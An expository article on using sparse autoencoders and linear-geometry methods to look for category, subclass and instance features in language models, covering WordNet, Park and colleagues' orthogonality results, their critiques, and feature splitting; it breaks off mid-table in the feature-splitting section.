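# Sparse autoencoders and the search for category, subclass and instance features in language models

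## Category relations and sparse autoencoders: the background

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, often a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name. In *Position*, a review and defence of the method, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list parts that respond to Arabic text, to citations in scientific papers and to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can also look for the categories people use to sort the world, and for the relations between those categories. The sentences "a robin is a bird", "birds are animals" and "Paris is a city" use the same verb for different relations, so a test that finds one of these relations in a model may show nothing about the others.

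### Three relations behind one verb

"Birds are animals" expresses the subclass relation between two classes, since every bird is an animal. Linguists call the broader word ("animal") the hypernym and the narrower one ("bird") the hyponym. "Paris is a city" expresses the instance relation between one particular thing and a class. "A robin is a bird" can express either relation, depending on whether the speaker means robins in general or a particular robin. Category membership is the looser relation that covers both readings. An experimenter who sorts a list of words into birds and everything else is measuring category membership.

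Subclass is set inclusion, which is transitive. If $R$ is the set of robins, $B$ the set of birds and $A$ the set of animals, then $R \subseteq B$ and $B \subseteq A$, so $R \subseteq A$. Inclusion is not symmetric, since not every animal is a bird. The instance relation is set membership, and if $x \in R$ and $R \subseteq B$, then $x \in B$. Schubert (2021), in *Semantic Nets*, gives the same rule for a diagram with two sorts of arrow, "element of" and "subset of". One element-of arrow followed by any number of subset-of arrows leads from an individual to a set that contains it. For example, Fido is an element of the set of dogs, which is a subset of the set of mammals, so Fido is a mammal.

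The element-of relation is not transitive: if A is an element of B and B is an element of C, it does not follow that A is an element of C. For example, Fido is a dog, and the dog is a species, but Fido is not a species. In "Fido is a dog", the word "dog" names a class that contains Fido. In "the dog is a species", that class is itself an element of a collection that also contains the horse and the robin.

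People confuse instances with subclasses on a large scale. Wikidata, the openly edited knowledge base, has separate properties for "instance of" and "subclass of", and it lets a class be an instance of another class. "Monarch of Italy", for example, is an instance of "hereditary title", although no king of Italy was a hereditary title. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) sorts classes by order. A first-order class has only individuals as instances, a second-order class has only first-order classes as instances, and so on upwards. No class with any instances can have two fixed orders. Yet about 98 percent of the 2.4 million classes that are second-order according to Wikidata's statements also came out as first-order. Even "human" did not qualify as first-order in June 2024, in part because several humans were entered as instances of themselves. Anyone who draws test pairs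 for a language model from such a source has to clean them first, or the labels will mix the two relations.

### "Is-a" in semantic networks and in WordNet

The ambiguity is an old problem in artificial intelligence. From the 1960s researchers drew semantic networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for concepts and links for relations, and the backbone of most of them was a link with the label "is-a". Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued what different systems had meant by it. According to the summary that Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, gives of this catalogue, the link had four meanings between one class and another:

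- set inclusion, as with Asian elephants and elephants;
- a universal conditional, "for every x, if x is an Asian elephant then x is an elephant";
- "a kind of", a narrower version of the conditional that applies only to kinds and not to arbitrary properties;
- conceptual containment, where one description includes another, as "triangle" includes "polygon".

"Is-a" had four more meanings when it linked an individual to a class. Clyde the elephant could be an element of a set, the subject of a predicate, or a structured description built on the pattern of the class. The fourth meaning is abstraction, where "the elephant" denotes the typical member of the class, as in a sentence about why poachers value the elephant. Brachman proposed breaking "is-a" into its components and building representation languages from those.

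Weida found that the class-to-class meanings differ more in nuance than in substance. Weida was also sceptical about the distinction between classes and individuals, remarking that nobody had yet identified truly useful inferences that result from it. The Fido case suggests that the distinction is useful for blocking a false inference. Brachman's distinction between inclusion and containment matters for experiments that record when two units of a network are active. Such an experiment compares two sets of occasions, so it can at best establish inclusion. It can't establish containment, such as whether "bird" is part of what the model represents about robins.

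WordNet, a lexical database of English and a common source of word pairs for experiments, went through the same correction. It groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links each noun synset to its hypernyms. Early versions encoded "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman" in the same way. Miller and Hristea (2006) describe in *WordNet Nouns* how they separated the two relations. One intuitive guide is that "women are numerous" makes sense but "Rosa Parks is numerous" does not. No automatic rule was adequate, because many capitalised nouns do not name individuals, so Miller and Hristea checked 24,073 candidate synsets by hand. They tagged a noun as an instance when they knew of a unique referent, which gave 7,671 instances.

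Since version 2.1, WordNet has used two symbols for hypernyms. The sign @ marks an ordinary hypernym, as in {peach, drupe,@}, which means "all peaches are drupes". The sign @i marks an instance hypernym, as in {Berlin, city,@i}. The relation in "birds are animals" is marked @, and the one in "Paris is a city" is marked @i.

Some decisions were difficult. Beethoven the composer is an instance, but "Beethoven" in "she loved to listen to Beethoven" refers to a class of compositions. Tylenol is a class, since one can take two Tylenol. Miller and Hristea disagreed about the Bible, and settled on a class whose instances are the Vulgate, the King James and other versions. They did not count languages as instances. They also ruled out an instance of an instance as meaningless, so WordNet cannot represent the dog as an instance of "species". A test built from WordNet pairs can contrast robin and bird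 with Berlin and city, but it cannot include the Fido problem.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's activation. The activation for "robin" in a sentence has to carry whatever information the later layers use, such as that the word is a singular noun, and perhaps that it refers to a bird and that this bird is building a nest.

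Looking for "bird" in a single neuron, one entry of the list, mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. The leading alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, the starting point of *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). According to this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If $d$ is the direction for "bird", the dot product $a \cdot d$ measures how much "bird" the activation $a$ contains, and $d$ may have small components in thousands of neurons.

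Directions at right angles to each other can be read without interference, but a space has only as many of them as it has dimensions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent more concepts than that. In superposition, the proposed solution, the directions overlap slightly so that far more of them fit. A reading along one direction then picks up a little of every other active one, but this interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are active on any one token. Sparse autoencoders also rely on this sparsity.

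### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation $a$ and computes two things from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It produces a list $z$ with one number per latent, and there are usually many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Chanin and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant of it. A latent fires on a token when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction in activation space. To produce the reconstruction $\hat{a}$, the decoder multiplies the direction of each latent that fires by that latent's number, then adds the results and a constant vector. The latents and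 their directions make up the SAE's dictionary.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. A common form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps only the $K$ largest values on each token, setting the rest to zero. The average number of latents active on a token is the SAE's L0.

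To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $(1, 0)$ for "bird", $(0, 1)$ for "city" and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ for "past tense". The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of $-0.5$ for each latent, and the decoder has no bias. The token "robin" has the activation $(2, 0.3)$.

| Latent | Encoder sum | After ReLU | Contribution to the reconstruction |
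|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0) |
| city | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 | none |
| past tense | −1.2 − 0.24 − 0.5 = −1.94 | 0 | none |

The reconstruction $(1.5, 0)$ differs from the activation by $(0.5, 0.3)$, so the squared error is $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds $0.15$, for a loss of $0.49$. A TopK version with $K = 1$ and no biases would keep the value 2 for "bird", discard the 0.3 for "city" and reconstruct $(2, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.09. In both versions, one latent fires and the reconstruction omits the small component along "city".

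The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. It has no term for concepts such as "bird", so a dictionary can score well without dividing the model's representations the way a taxonomist would. The labels in the table come from people, who look at the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly and guess what those tokens have in common. When there are thousands of latents, researchers have a language model guess the labels. They then have a model mark fresh texts for the guessed concept and check how well the marks agree with the latent's firing. Terminology can hide the gap between label and latent. Peng and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the SAE's own unit a "feature". It is safer to call that unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for a property that the language model itself represents, because whether a given latent matches a feature is usually the question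 being studied.

### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property. To build one for "bird", they would collect activations for many nouns, label each noun as bird or not, and fit a logistic regression, which learns one direction and a threshold. They would then measure the probe's precision and recall on nouns left out of training. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the birds that it identifies. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and is high only when both are high.

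The same scores apply to SAE latents. A k-sparse probe can use only $k$ latents. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues fit an L1-penalized logistic regression on all the latents and keep the $k$ with the largest weights. They then train an ordinary probe on those alone. With $k = 1$, F1 measures how well a single latent identifies "bird". If F1 jumps when $k$ goes from 1 to 2, the category is probably spread over two latents, a sign of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one.

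An ordinary probe is hard to beat when the experimenter can name the category in advance. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers on SAE latents did no better than classifiers on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. One likely reason is that a reconstruction loses information and cannot add any. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs work best for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand, though they also cite newer work in which SAEs compare better on known ones. By that reasoning, a "bird" feature would be interesting because the SAE found the category without a list of birds, not because it can detect birds.

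A probe can also succeed on information that the model never uses. Ablation addresses this by setting one latent to zero and measuring what changes downstream. To keep everything else fixed, Chanin and colleagues add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy case, ablating "bird" turns $(2, 0.3)$ into $(0.5, 0.3)$. They measure the effect using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, and subtract the mean logit of the wrong answers from the logit of the correct one. They applied this measure to the first letters of words, but it can be applied directly to categories. After the prompt "A robin is a", one would compare the logit of "bird" with the mean logit of "fish", "tree" and "tool". If ablation reduced the difference, the latent would have been helping the correct answer.

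Steering works the opposite way, in that the experimenter raises a latent's value, which adds more of its decoder direction to the activation, and watches the output. Raising "bird" by 3 in the toy case gives $(5, 0.3)$. Anthropic steered with a latent to make a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into every response. However, prompting and finetuning both controlled models better than SAE steering in an evaluation by Wu and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues also review. In the study of categories, steering is mainly a causal test. It can show that pushing the activation along a direction makes the model talk about birds, but not that the model uses that direction to classify robins.

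### Three targets

The simplest thing to look for is a category latent, which fires on the members of a category. It corresponds to a one-place predicate, such as "x is a bird". For "a robin is a bird", the evidence would be a latent that fires on "robin" and nearly all other birds, including penguins and ostriches, but not on bats or aeroplanes. By itself, such a latent is not evidence of how "bird" relates to "animal" or any other class.

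A parent-child pairing joins two latents, one for the broader concept and one for the narrower. Chanin and colleagues define the hierarchy for features by implication: whenever the child is active, the parent must be active too. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, who worked with image data, turn this into a score for latents,

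$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active}),$$

which they call the activation implication score. It is the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent fires too, and a plainer name for that share is activation coverage. For "a robin is a bird", the evidence would be a "bird" latent that fires on almost every token where a "robin" latent fires, while the "robin" latent fires on only a fraction of the tokens where "bird" does. Two complications attach to this. An SAE can fail the test even when the model represents both concepts, through feature absorption, in which the parent latent stops firing where the child fires. And a pair can pass it without being a subclass pair. Grandien and colleagues deliberately count "tennis" and "tennis racket" as parent and child, since the racket is a more specific aspect of tennis, but a racket is not a kind of tennis.

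The remaining target is a relation latent, which would represent "is a kind of" itself, whatever the two terms are, and so correspond to a two-place predicate. Semantic networks show that a system need not have such a unit. In the simplest networks the relation is only a label on the link between two nodes, whereas in the propositional networks that Schubert describes, the predicate of a sentence gets its own node. Weida credits KL-ONE, an early knowledge-representation system, with being the first to give relations the same standing as concepts. A language model could also do without a unit for the relation, completing "a robin is a" correctly from the activation of "robin" alone. The evidence for a relation latent would be that it fires on "a robin is a bird" and on unrelated pairs such as hammer and tool, but not on "a robin eats a worm", and that ablating it weakens the model's answers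 about what kind of thing each of these subjects is. Such a latent might also represent the relation in "Paris is a city", since early WordNet used a single symbol for both relations, or the model might represent the instance relation separately.

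## How categories and subcategories are arranged in activation space

If a model represents "bird" and "animal" as directions, those directions should be related, since every bird is an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derived what the relation should be and looked for it in two open models. They studied the vectors a model uses to choose its next word, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers. Even so, their geometry gives a definite prediction of what a good SAE dictionary would contain.

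### A vector for "is an animal"

A language model stores one output vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. To predict the next token after a text $x$, it compares its final activation $\lambda(x)$ with every unembedding $\gamma(y)$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

The dot product is the logit of token $y$. Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues transform the unembeddings:

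$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - E[\gamma]\big)$$

This transformation, called whitening, moves the average unembedding to the origin and rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. A matching change to the activations keeps the model's predictions the same. Whitening is meant to make angles meaningful. Park, Choe and Veitch had earlier shown that a suitable transformation puts concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, at right angles, and they use whitening as an estimate of that transformation.

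By their definition, a vector represents "is an animal" if adding any positive multiple of it to the activation makes animal words more likely. The addition must not change the probabilities of unrelated concepts, such as the language of the text, or the relative probabilities of different animals. If it favoured birds over fish, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

This requirement determines the dot products. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the activation raises the logit of token $y$ by $\ell \cdot g(y)$. The odds between "dog" and "cat" stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with $\ell$, and the same holds for any two non-animal words, such as "car" and "flower". All animal words therefore share one value and all other words share another, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues use the animal words' value to give the direction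 a length, so that

$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \|\ell_w\|^2 & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In this idealisation, every animal word projects onto the tip of the animal vector, and "penguin" is exactly as much a bird word as "robin". Park and colleagues expect a trained model only to approximate this, with some scatter around the two values.

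### Corners and right angles

Suppose birds, fish and mammals are the only animals. In three coordinates of the whitened space, every bird word is at $(3,0,0)$, every fish word is at $(0,3,0)$, every mammal word is at $(0,0,3)$, and all other words are zero. The three nonzero points are also the vectors for the three categories. The animal vector is $(1,1,1)$, because its dot product with every animal word is 3, which is also its squared length.

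Park and colleagues represent a set of sibling categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the category vectors. Here the polytope is the triangle joining the three points. If the model can freely set the probabilities of $k$ mutually exclusive categories, the polytope is a simplex with $k$ corners, the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron.

Their main theorem says that the step from a parent to its child is orthogonal to the parent:

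$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

In the example, the step from animal to bird is $(2,-1,-1)$, and its dot product with the animal vector $(1,1,1)$ is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. In the proof, this step represents the contrast between birds and all other animals. Moving along the animal vector must not affect this contrast, because it is a distinction among animals, so the step and the animal vector must be at right angles. The table shows how much each word's logit changes after adding a vector from the example to the activation.

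| Added vector | Bird words | Fish words | Mammal words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, (1, 1, 1) | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| animal to bird, (2, −1, −1) | +6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| fish to bird, (3, −3, 0) | +9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

By the same theorem, the animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between any two of its subcategories, and so to the whole triangle. The contrast between plants and animals is orthogonal to the contrast between birds and fish. Successive steps down the tree, such as organism to animal and animal to bird, are orthogonal to each other. By Pythagoras, a narrower concept has a longer vector than its parent. In the example, the squared length of "bird" is 9, the sum of 3 from "animal" and 6 from the step from "animal" to "bird".

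### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 vocabulary tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet synset, they collected the vocabulary words under it, so "dog" counts for both "mammal" and "animal". They kept the synsets with at least 50 words, which left 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. Here, one synset is below another if its words are a subset of the other's, which is the definition of a subclass applied to vocabulary lists.

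Park and colleagues estimated each synset's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words cluster tightly and lie far from other words. They fitted it on 70 percent of the words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most noun synsets, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the unembeddings were shuffled among the tokens, the held-out members also averaged about 0. The category vectors therefore generalise to words not used to fit them, and they do so because of what the words mean.

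Adding the plant-to-animal contrast to an activation shifted the logit difference between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average. The difference between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so some pairs moved noticeably. These figures are calculated from dot products between stored vectors, so they are the same for every prompt and don't measure what a steered model would write.

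The cosine between the parent vector and the parent-to-child step was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the theorem predicts. The results for verbs were similar, as were those for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. But these results depend on whitening, since the cosines were no longer close to 0 when Gemma's unembeddings were centred but not whitened.

### The same shapes for nonsense categories

Two posts on the forum LessWrong argued that this geometry appears almost everywhere. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), the user 7vik ran the code of Park and colleagues on two new word lists. One sorted emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and the other sorted random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" into five meaningless categories of about 100 words each. The meaningless categories formed simplices, and their plots showed the same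 right angles as the animal plots. Joy and sadness also appeared orthogonal, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The second post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), reported the same shapes for animal categories after replacing the model's unembeddings with random, untrained vectors.

The posts attribute this to high dimension and to whitening. Two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions have an average dot product of 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so almost any two unrelated vectors look orthogonal. Simplices are just as easy to obtain. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

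Whitening adds to the effect by removing correlations between dimensions. *Intricacies* considers a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. It defines a made-up category "blegg" for the letters a, b and c, and subcategories "lant", "nant" and "blip" for one letter each. The theorem then holds for these made-up words. The post defines the blegg vector as the sum of its three token vectors, which doesn't quite work, but their average does. The arithmetic is then the same as in the bird, fish and mammal example, which didn't depend on what the labels meant. Gemma has over 100 times as many tokens as dimensions, so the argument can hold only approximately in a real model.

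A reader, TomasD, pointed out that random words from ChatGPT may not be random enough and repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The simplices still appeared, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

Kiho Park, the first author of the criticised paper, agreed in a comment that the original experiments had lacked baselines and described new ones. Park also disputed the emotion plot, which was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, so the two were mildly similar. According to 7vik, the paper's authors also argued by email that the theory does not require "sad" and "joy" to be opposites, because a text can make both more likely.

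One new baseline replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child moved far from 0. High dimension alone would predict this, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If two vectors of equal length are orthogonal, the step from the first to the second has a cosine of −0.71 with the first. The theorem applies only if the child's vector contains the parent's, and two random vectors would not meet that condition.

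The other baseline was less favourable to the paper. Shuffled unembeddings also produced orthogonality, as long as the child's words were a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues explain why with a simplified calculation. Suppose that all word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and that each category's vector is the average of its words. Let the child have $N_a$ words and the parent $N_a + N_b$, and let $d$ be the squared length of a word vector. Then

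$$v_{\text{child}} \cdot v_{\text{parent}} = \frac{d}{N_a + N_b} = \|v_{\text{parent}}\|^2,$$

so the step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent for any nested word lists, whatever the words mean.

To remove this effect, they estimated each vector from its own random 70 percent of the words, so the parent's sample no longer contained the child's whole sample. The cosines for the real unembeddings stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled ones fell to around −0.2. The simplified calculation predicts such a drop because the parent's sample now includes only about 70 percent of the child's sampled words. For a parent with twice as many words as the child, it gives a cosine of −0.24. In the real model, bird words missing from the parent's sample still point towards "animal", so the cosine stays near 0.

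The polytopes alone are therefore poor evidence that a model represents a taxonomy, and so is orthogonality measured on nested word lists. The results from held-out words and split samples are better evidence because shuffling changes both.

In Gemma, the sibling categories "bird" and "mammal" have clearly positive cosines, but they are close to orthogonal after shuffling. Park and colleagues expected siblings to be similar because they share the parent's vector, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In the three-dimensional example, "bird" and "fish" both contain $(1,1,1)$ and are still orthogonal, because their steps away from "animal" partly oppose each other. The positive cosines therefore reflect something about how Gemma arranges related words that does not follow from the theorem.

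### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Word statistics could produce much of this structure. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the assumption that words close together in WordNet's hypernym graph appear near each other in text more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They measure this with

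$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. On English Wikipedia, the average of $M$ fell roughly exponentially as the number of steps between two words in the graph grew. The theory replaces the noisy individual values with this average, so that $M_{ij} = f(\text{distance})$ for a positive, decreasing function $f$.

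Older word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which assign each word one fixed vector, approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. These are also the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the words vary most. For a tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children, Nava and Wyart prove that each eigenvector can be chosen so that it either depends only on a word's depth in the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero everywhere else. The proof relies on symmetry, since swapping the two branches below "animal" changes no distances, so the matrix cannot mix that contrast with the others.

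The eigenvectors are also provably ordered. The one with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign on every word, so it does not distinguish the branches. Among the leading eigenvectors that contrast branches, those contrasting larger branches have eigenvalues at least as large as those contrasting smaller ones. The principal components therefore separate broad groups before narrow ones.

For example, "organism" could have the children "plant" and "animal", with "flower" and "tree" under "plant" and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". With the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted, $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, the leading contrast between the plant and animal branches has an eigenvalue of about 2.7. The contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish each have an eigenvalue of about 1.8. Because these two eigenvalues are equal, the third and fourth components of real data can be any mixture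 of the two contrasts.

To check the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each suitable root word in WordNet. They measured the overlap between the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors that the fitted curve predicts and the space spanned by those of word2vec-style embeddings built from Wikipedia. The overlap was well above a baseline with shuffled words, for trees under both "cognition" and "organism". It was also well above the baseline for the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, although the theory does not cover how a language model trains.

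Nava and Wyart then applied the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues, including its 70 percent samples, to embeddings built from the fitted curve alone. The parent-to-child steps were again nearly orthogonal to the parents, and using random parents again moved the cosines away from 0. This result shows that a simple pattern in word statistics is enough to pass the test, even with the split samples, which had answered the objection that the geometry would appear for any words at all. They conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies.

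Distance in a tree is also symmetric, so "bird" is as far from "animal" as "animal" is from "bird". A word is also two steps from both its sibling and its grandparent. The co-occurrence assumption treats these pairs alike, so a match with the theory partly reflects general relatedness, which is a problem for any test of category membership.

The theory also leaves out ambiguous words and the effect of context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared the activations of words across 23 models and found a common arrangement that they could not reduce to co-occurrence statistics. They also found that changing the context moves each word's activation in its own direction and by its own amount. In the layers they analysed, the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in these movements. A fixed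 vector for "bird" therefore only approximates what a model computes when "bird" appears in a sentence. Hu and colleagues did not test whether taxonomies depend on more than co-occurrence, so their findings limit the scope of Nava and Wyart's account but do not refute it.

### Taxonomies that exist only in the training data

With real words, nobody can fully separate what a model has learned about categories from what it has read about each member. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing words. They made trees with eight entities at the bottom, such as "bisder" and "ruper", and gave each branching point two properties shared by all the entities below it. They wrote these facts as ordinary sentences and mixed them into the data for continued training of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The invented text made up about 2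 to 4 percent of the tokens during the part of training that included it.

The sentences paired entities with properties, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". Shared properties were the only sign that entities belonged to the same category. To test whether the models learned these categories, Sobotka and colleagues gave one entity an extra property and withheld it from that entity's nearest sibling. The induction advantage is the log-probability the model assigns to this property for the sibling, minus the log-probability it assigns to properties seen only with entities outside the sibling's category. People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones similarly extend this to sparrows more readily than to whales.

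Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B both developed the preference. It disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from training, so the models had learned the preference from those properties. It also faded once training on the invented text stopped.

Sobotka and colleagues also found the tree in the models' activations. They applied a hierarchical clustering algorithm to the activations of the eight entities at layer 8, which is in the middle or later part of both networks. The result matched the invented tree perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly for Pythia 160M. The same procedure did not recover the tree in either model before it was given the invented text. Entities that shared a narrower category also had more similar activations. This is direct evidence of hierarchical structure in inner layers, though for small, tidy trees. The clustering groups similar entities but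 does not identify a vector for any category.

The induction advantage was larger when the base model had trained for longer on ordinary text. With the same data, it was smaller in larger models, both from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 billion to 7 billion in OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately, so there is less pressure on them to represent what the entities share. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and developed the induction advantage more slowly. The result is weak evidence about familiar categories such as "bird", for which a large model has seen vastly more text. For a new or rare category, though, a larger model may be a worse place to look for a category feature.

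### What an ideal dictionary would contain

Park and colleagues conclude that an SAE dictionary with separate latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have strongly overlapping directions, because the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal". They propose looking for the parent vector and the difference between each child and the parent, which here would be "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal".

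In the three-dimensional example, an activation at $(3,0,0)$ for "robin" would be the sum of the animal vector $(1,1,1)$ and the bird step $(2,-1,-1)$. Both latents would fire, and the animal latent would also fire for every fish and mammal. The bird step has a dot product of 6 with bird words and −3 with the others, so a ReLU would output zero for fish and mammals. Activation coverage would therefore be 100 percent. The child latent would represent "bird as opposed to other animals", but people reading its top examples would probably label it "bird".

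The usual training loss penalises this dictionary more than one with a single bird latent. If every latent's direction has length 1, a single bird latent with the value 3 reconstructs "robin" perfectly. The animal latent and the bird step would need values of about 1.7 and 2.4, so two latents would be active instead of one, and the L1 penalty would be about 4.2 instead of 3. Training for sparsity therefore favours using the bird latent alone and leaving the animal latent inactive, unless researchers change the SAE's design to keep the parent active.

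It is also uncertain how far the prediction applies to the activations that researchers train SAEs on. Whitening the unembeddings gives a suitable geometry only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the inner layers as an open question. Ordinary SAEs measure reconstruction error without whitening, and Gemma's output vectors were no longer orthogonal when they were not whitened. The method also covers only concepts that a single token can express. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, address both limits by fitting linear maps from a child's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one. One of their example hierarchies pairs Babe Ruth with "baseball player", which is an instance relation, although they write it with the subset sign.

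This geometry gives little reason to expect a latent for the relation between a class and its subclasses. The step from "animal" to "bird" is $(2,-1,-1)$ and the step from "animal" to "fish" is $(-1,2,-1)$. Both lead from a class to one of its subclasses, but their cosine is −0.5, so they point partly away from each other. The relation between parent and child appears as a right angle between two vectors, while an SAE latent has only one direction to represent it. If a model does have a feature for "is a kind of", it would have to come from how the model processes a sentence about two terms, which the output vectors of single words cannot show.

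## Feature splitting, and which subclasses and instances get a feature of their own

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can divide them at different levels of detail. One may have a single latent for birds, while another has separate latents for gulls, robins and penguins. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to occur as dictionaries become larger or sparser. Chanin and colleagues credit its first description to Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model in 2023.

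Bricken and colleagues' best-known example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, and the one with 4,096 had three. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the three as firing on letters, on digits, and on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. These latents do not divide base64 strings into separate subclasses, because most strings contain both letters and digits, and the third latent depends on what the string encodes. Bricken and colleagues found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the successive dictionaries did not form a tree.

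Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* that splitting also occurs in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which represent a whole document with one vector. Features for individuals can split too. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. San Francisco is a single city with no subclasses, so the eleven latents must represent something else, such as parts of the city or contexts in which people mention it. Finding narrower latents under a broad one therefore doesn't prove that the broad one stands for a class.

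### Why a broad latent can disappear

An invented example shows how training can remove a category latent even when the model represents the category. Suppose "robin" and "penguin" are equally common and have activations $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The first coordinate represents "bird" and the second distinguishes the two species. The table compares three dictionaries, with every latent's direction scaled to length 1 and a sparsity constant $\lambda$ of 0.1.

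| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Sum of latent values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.30 |
| bird, robin offset, penguin offset | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| robin, penguin | 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

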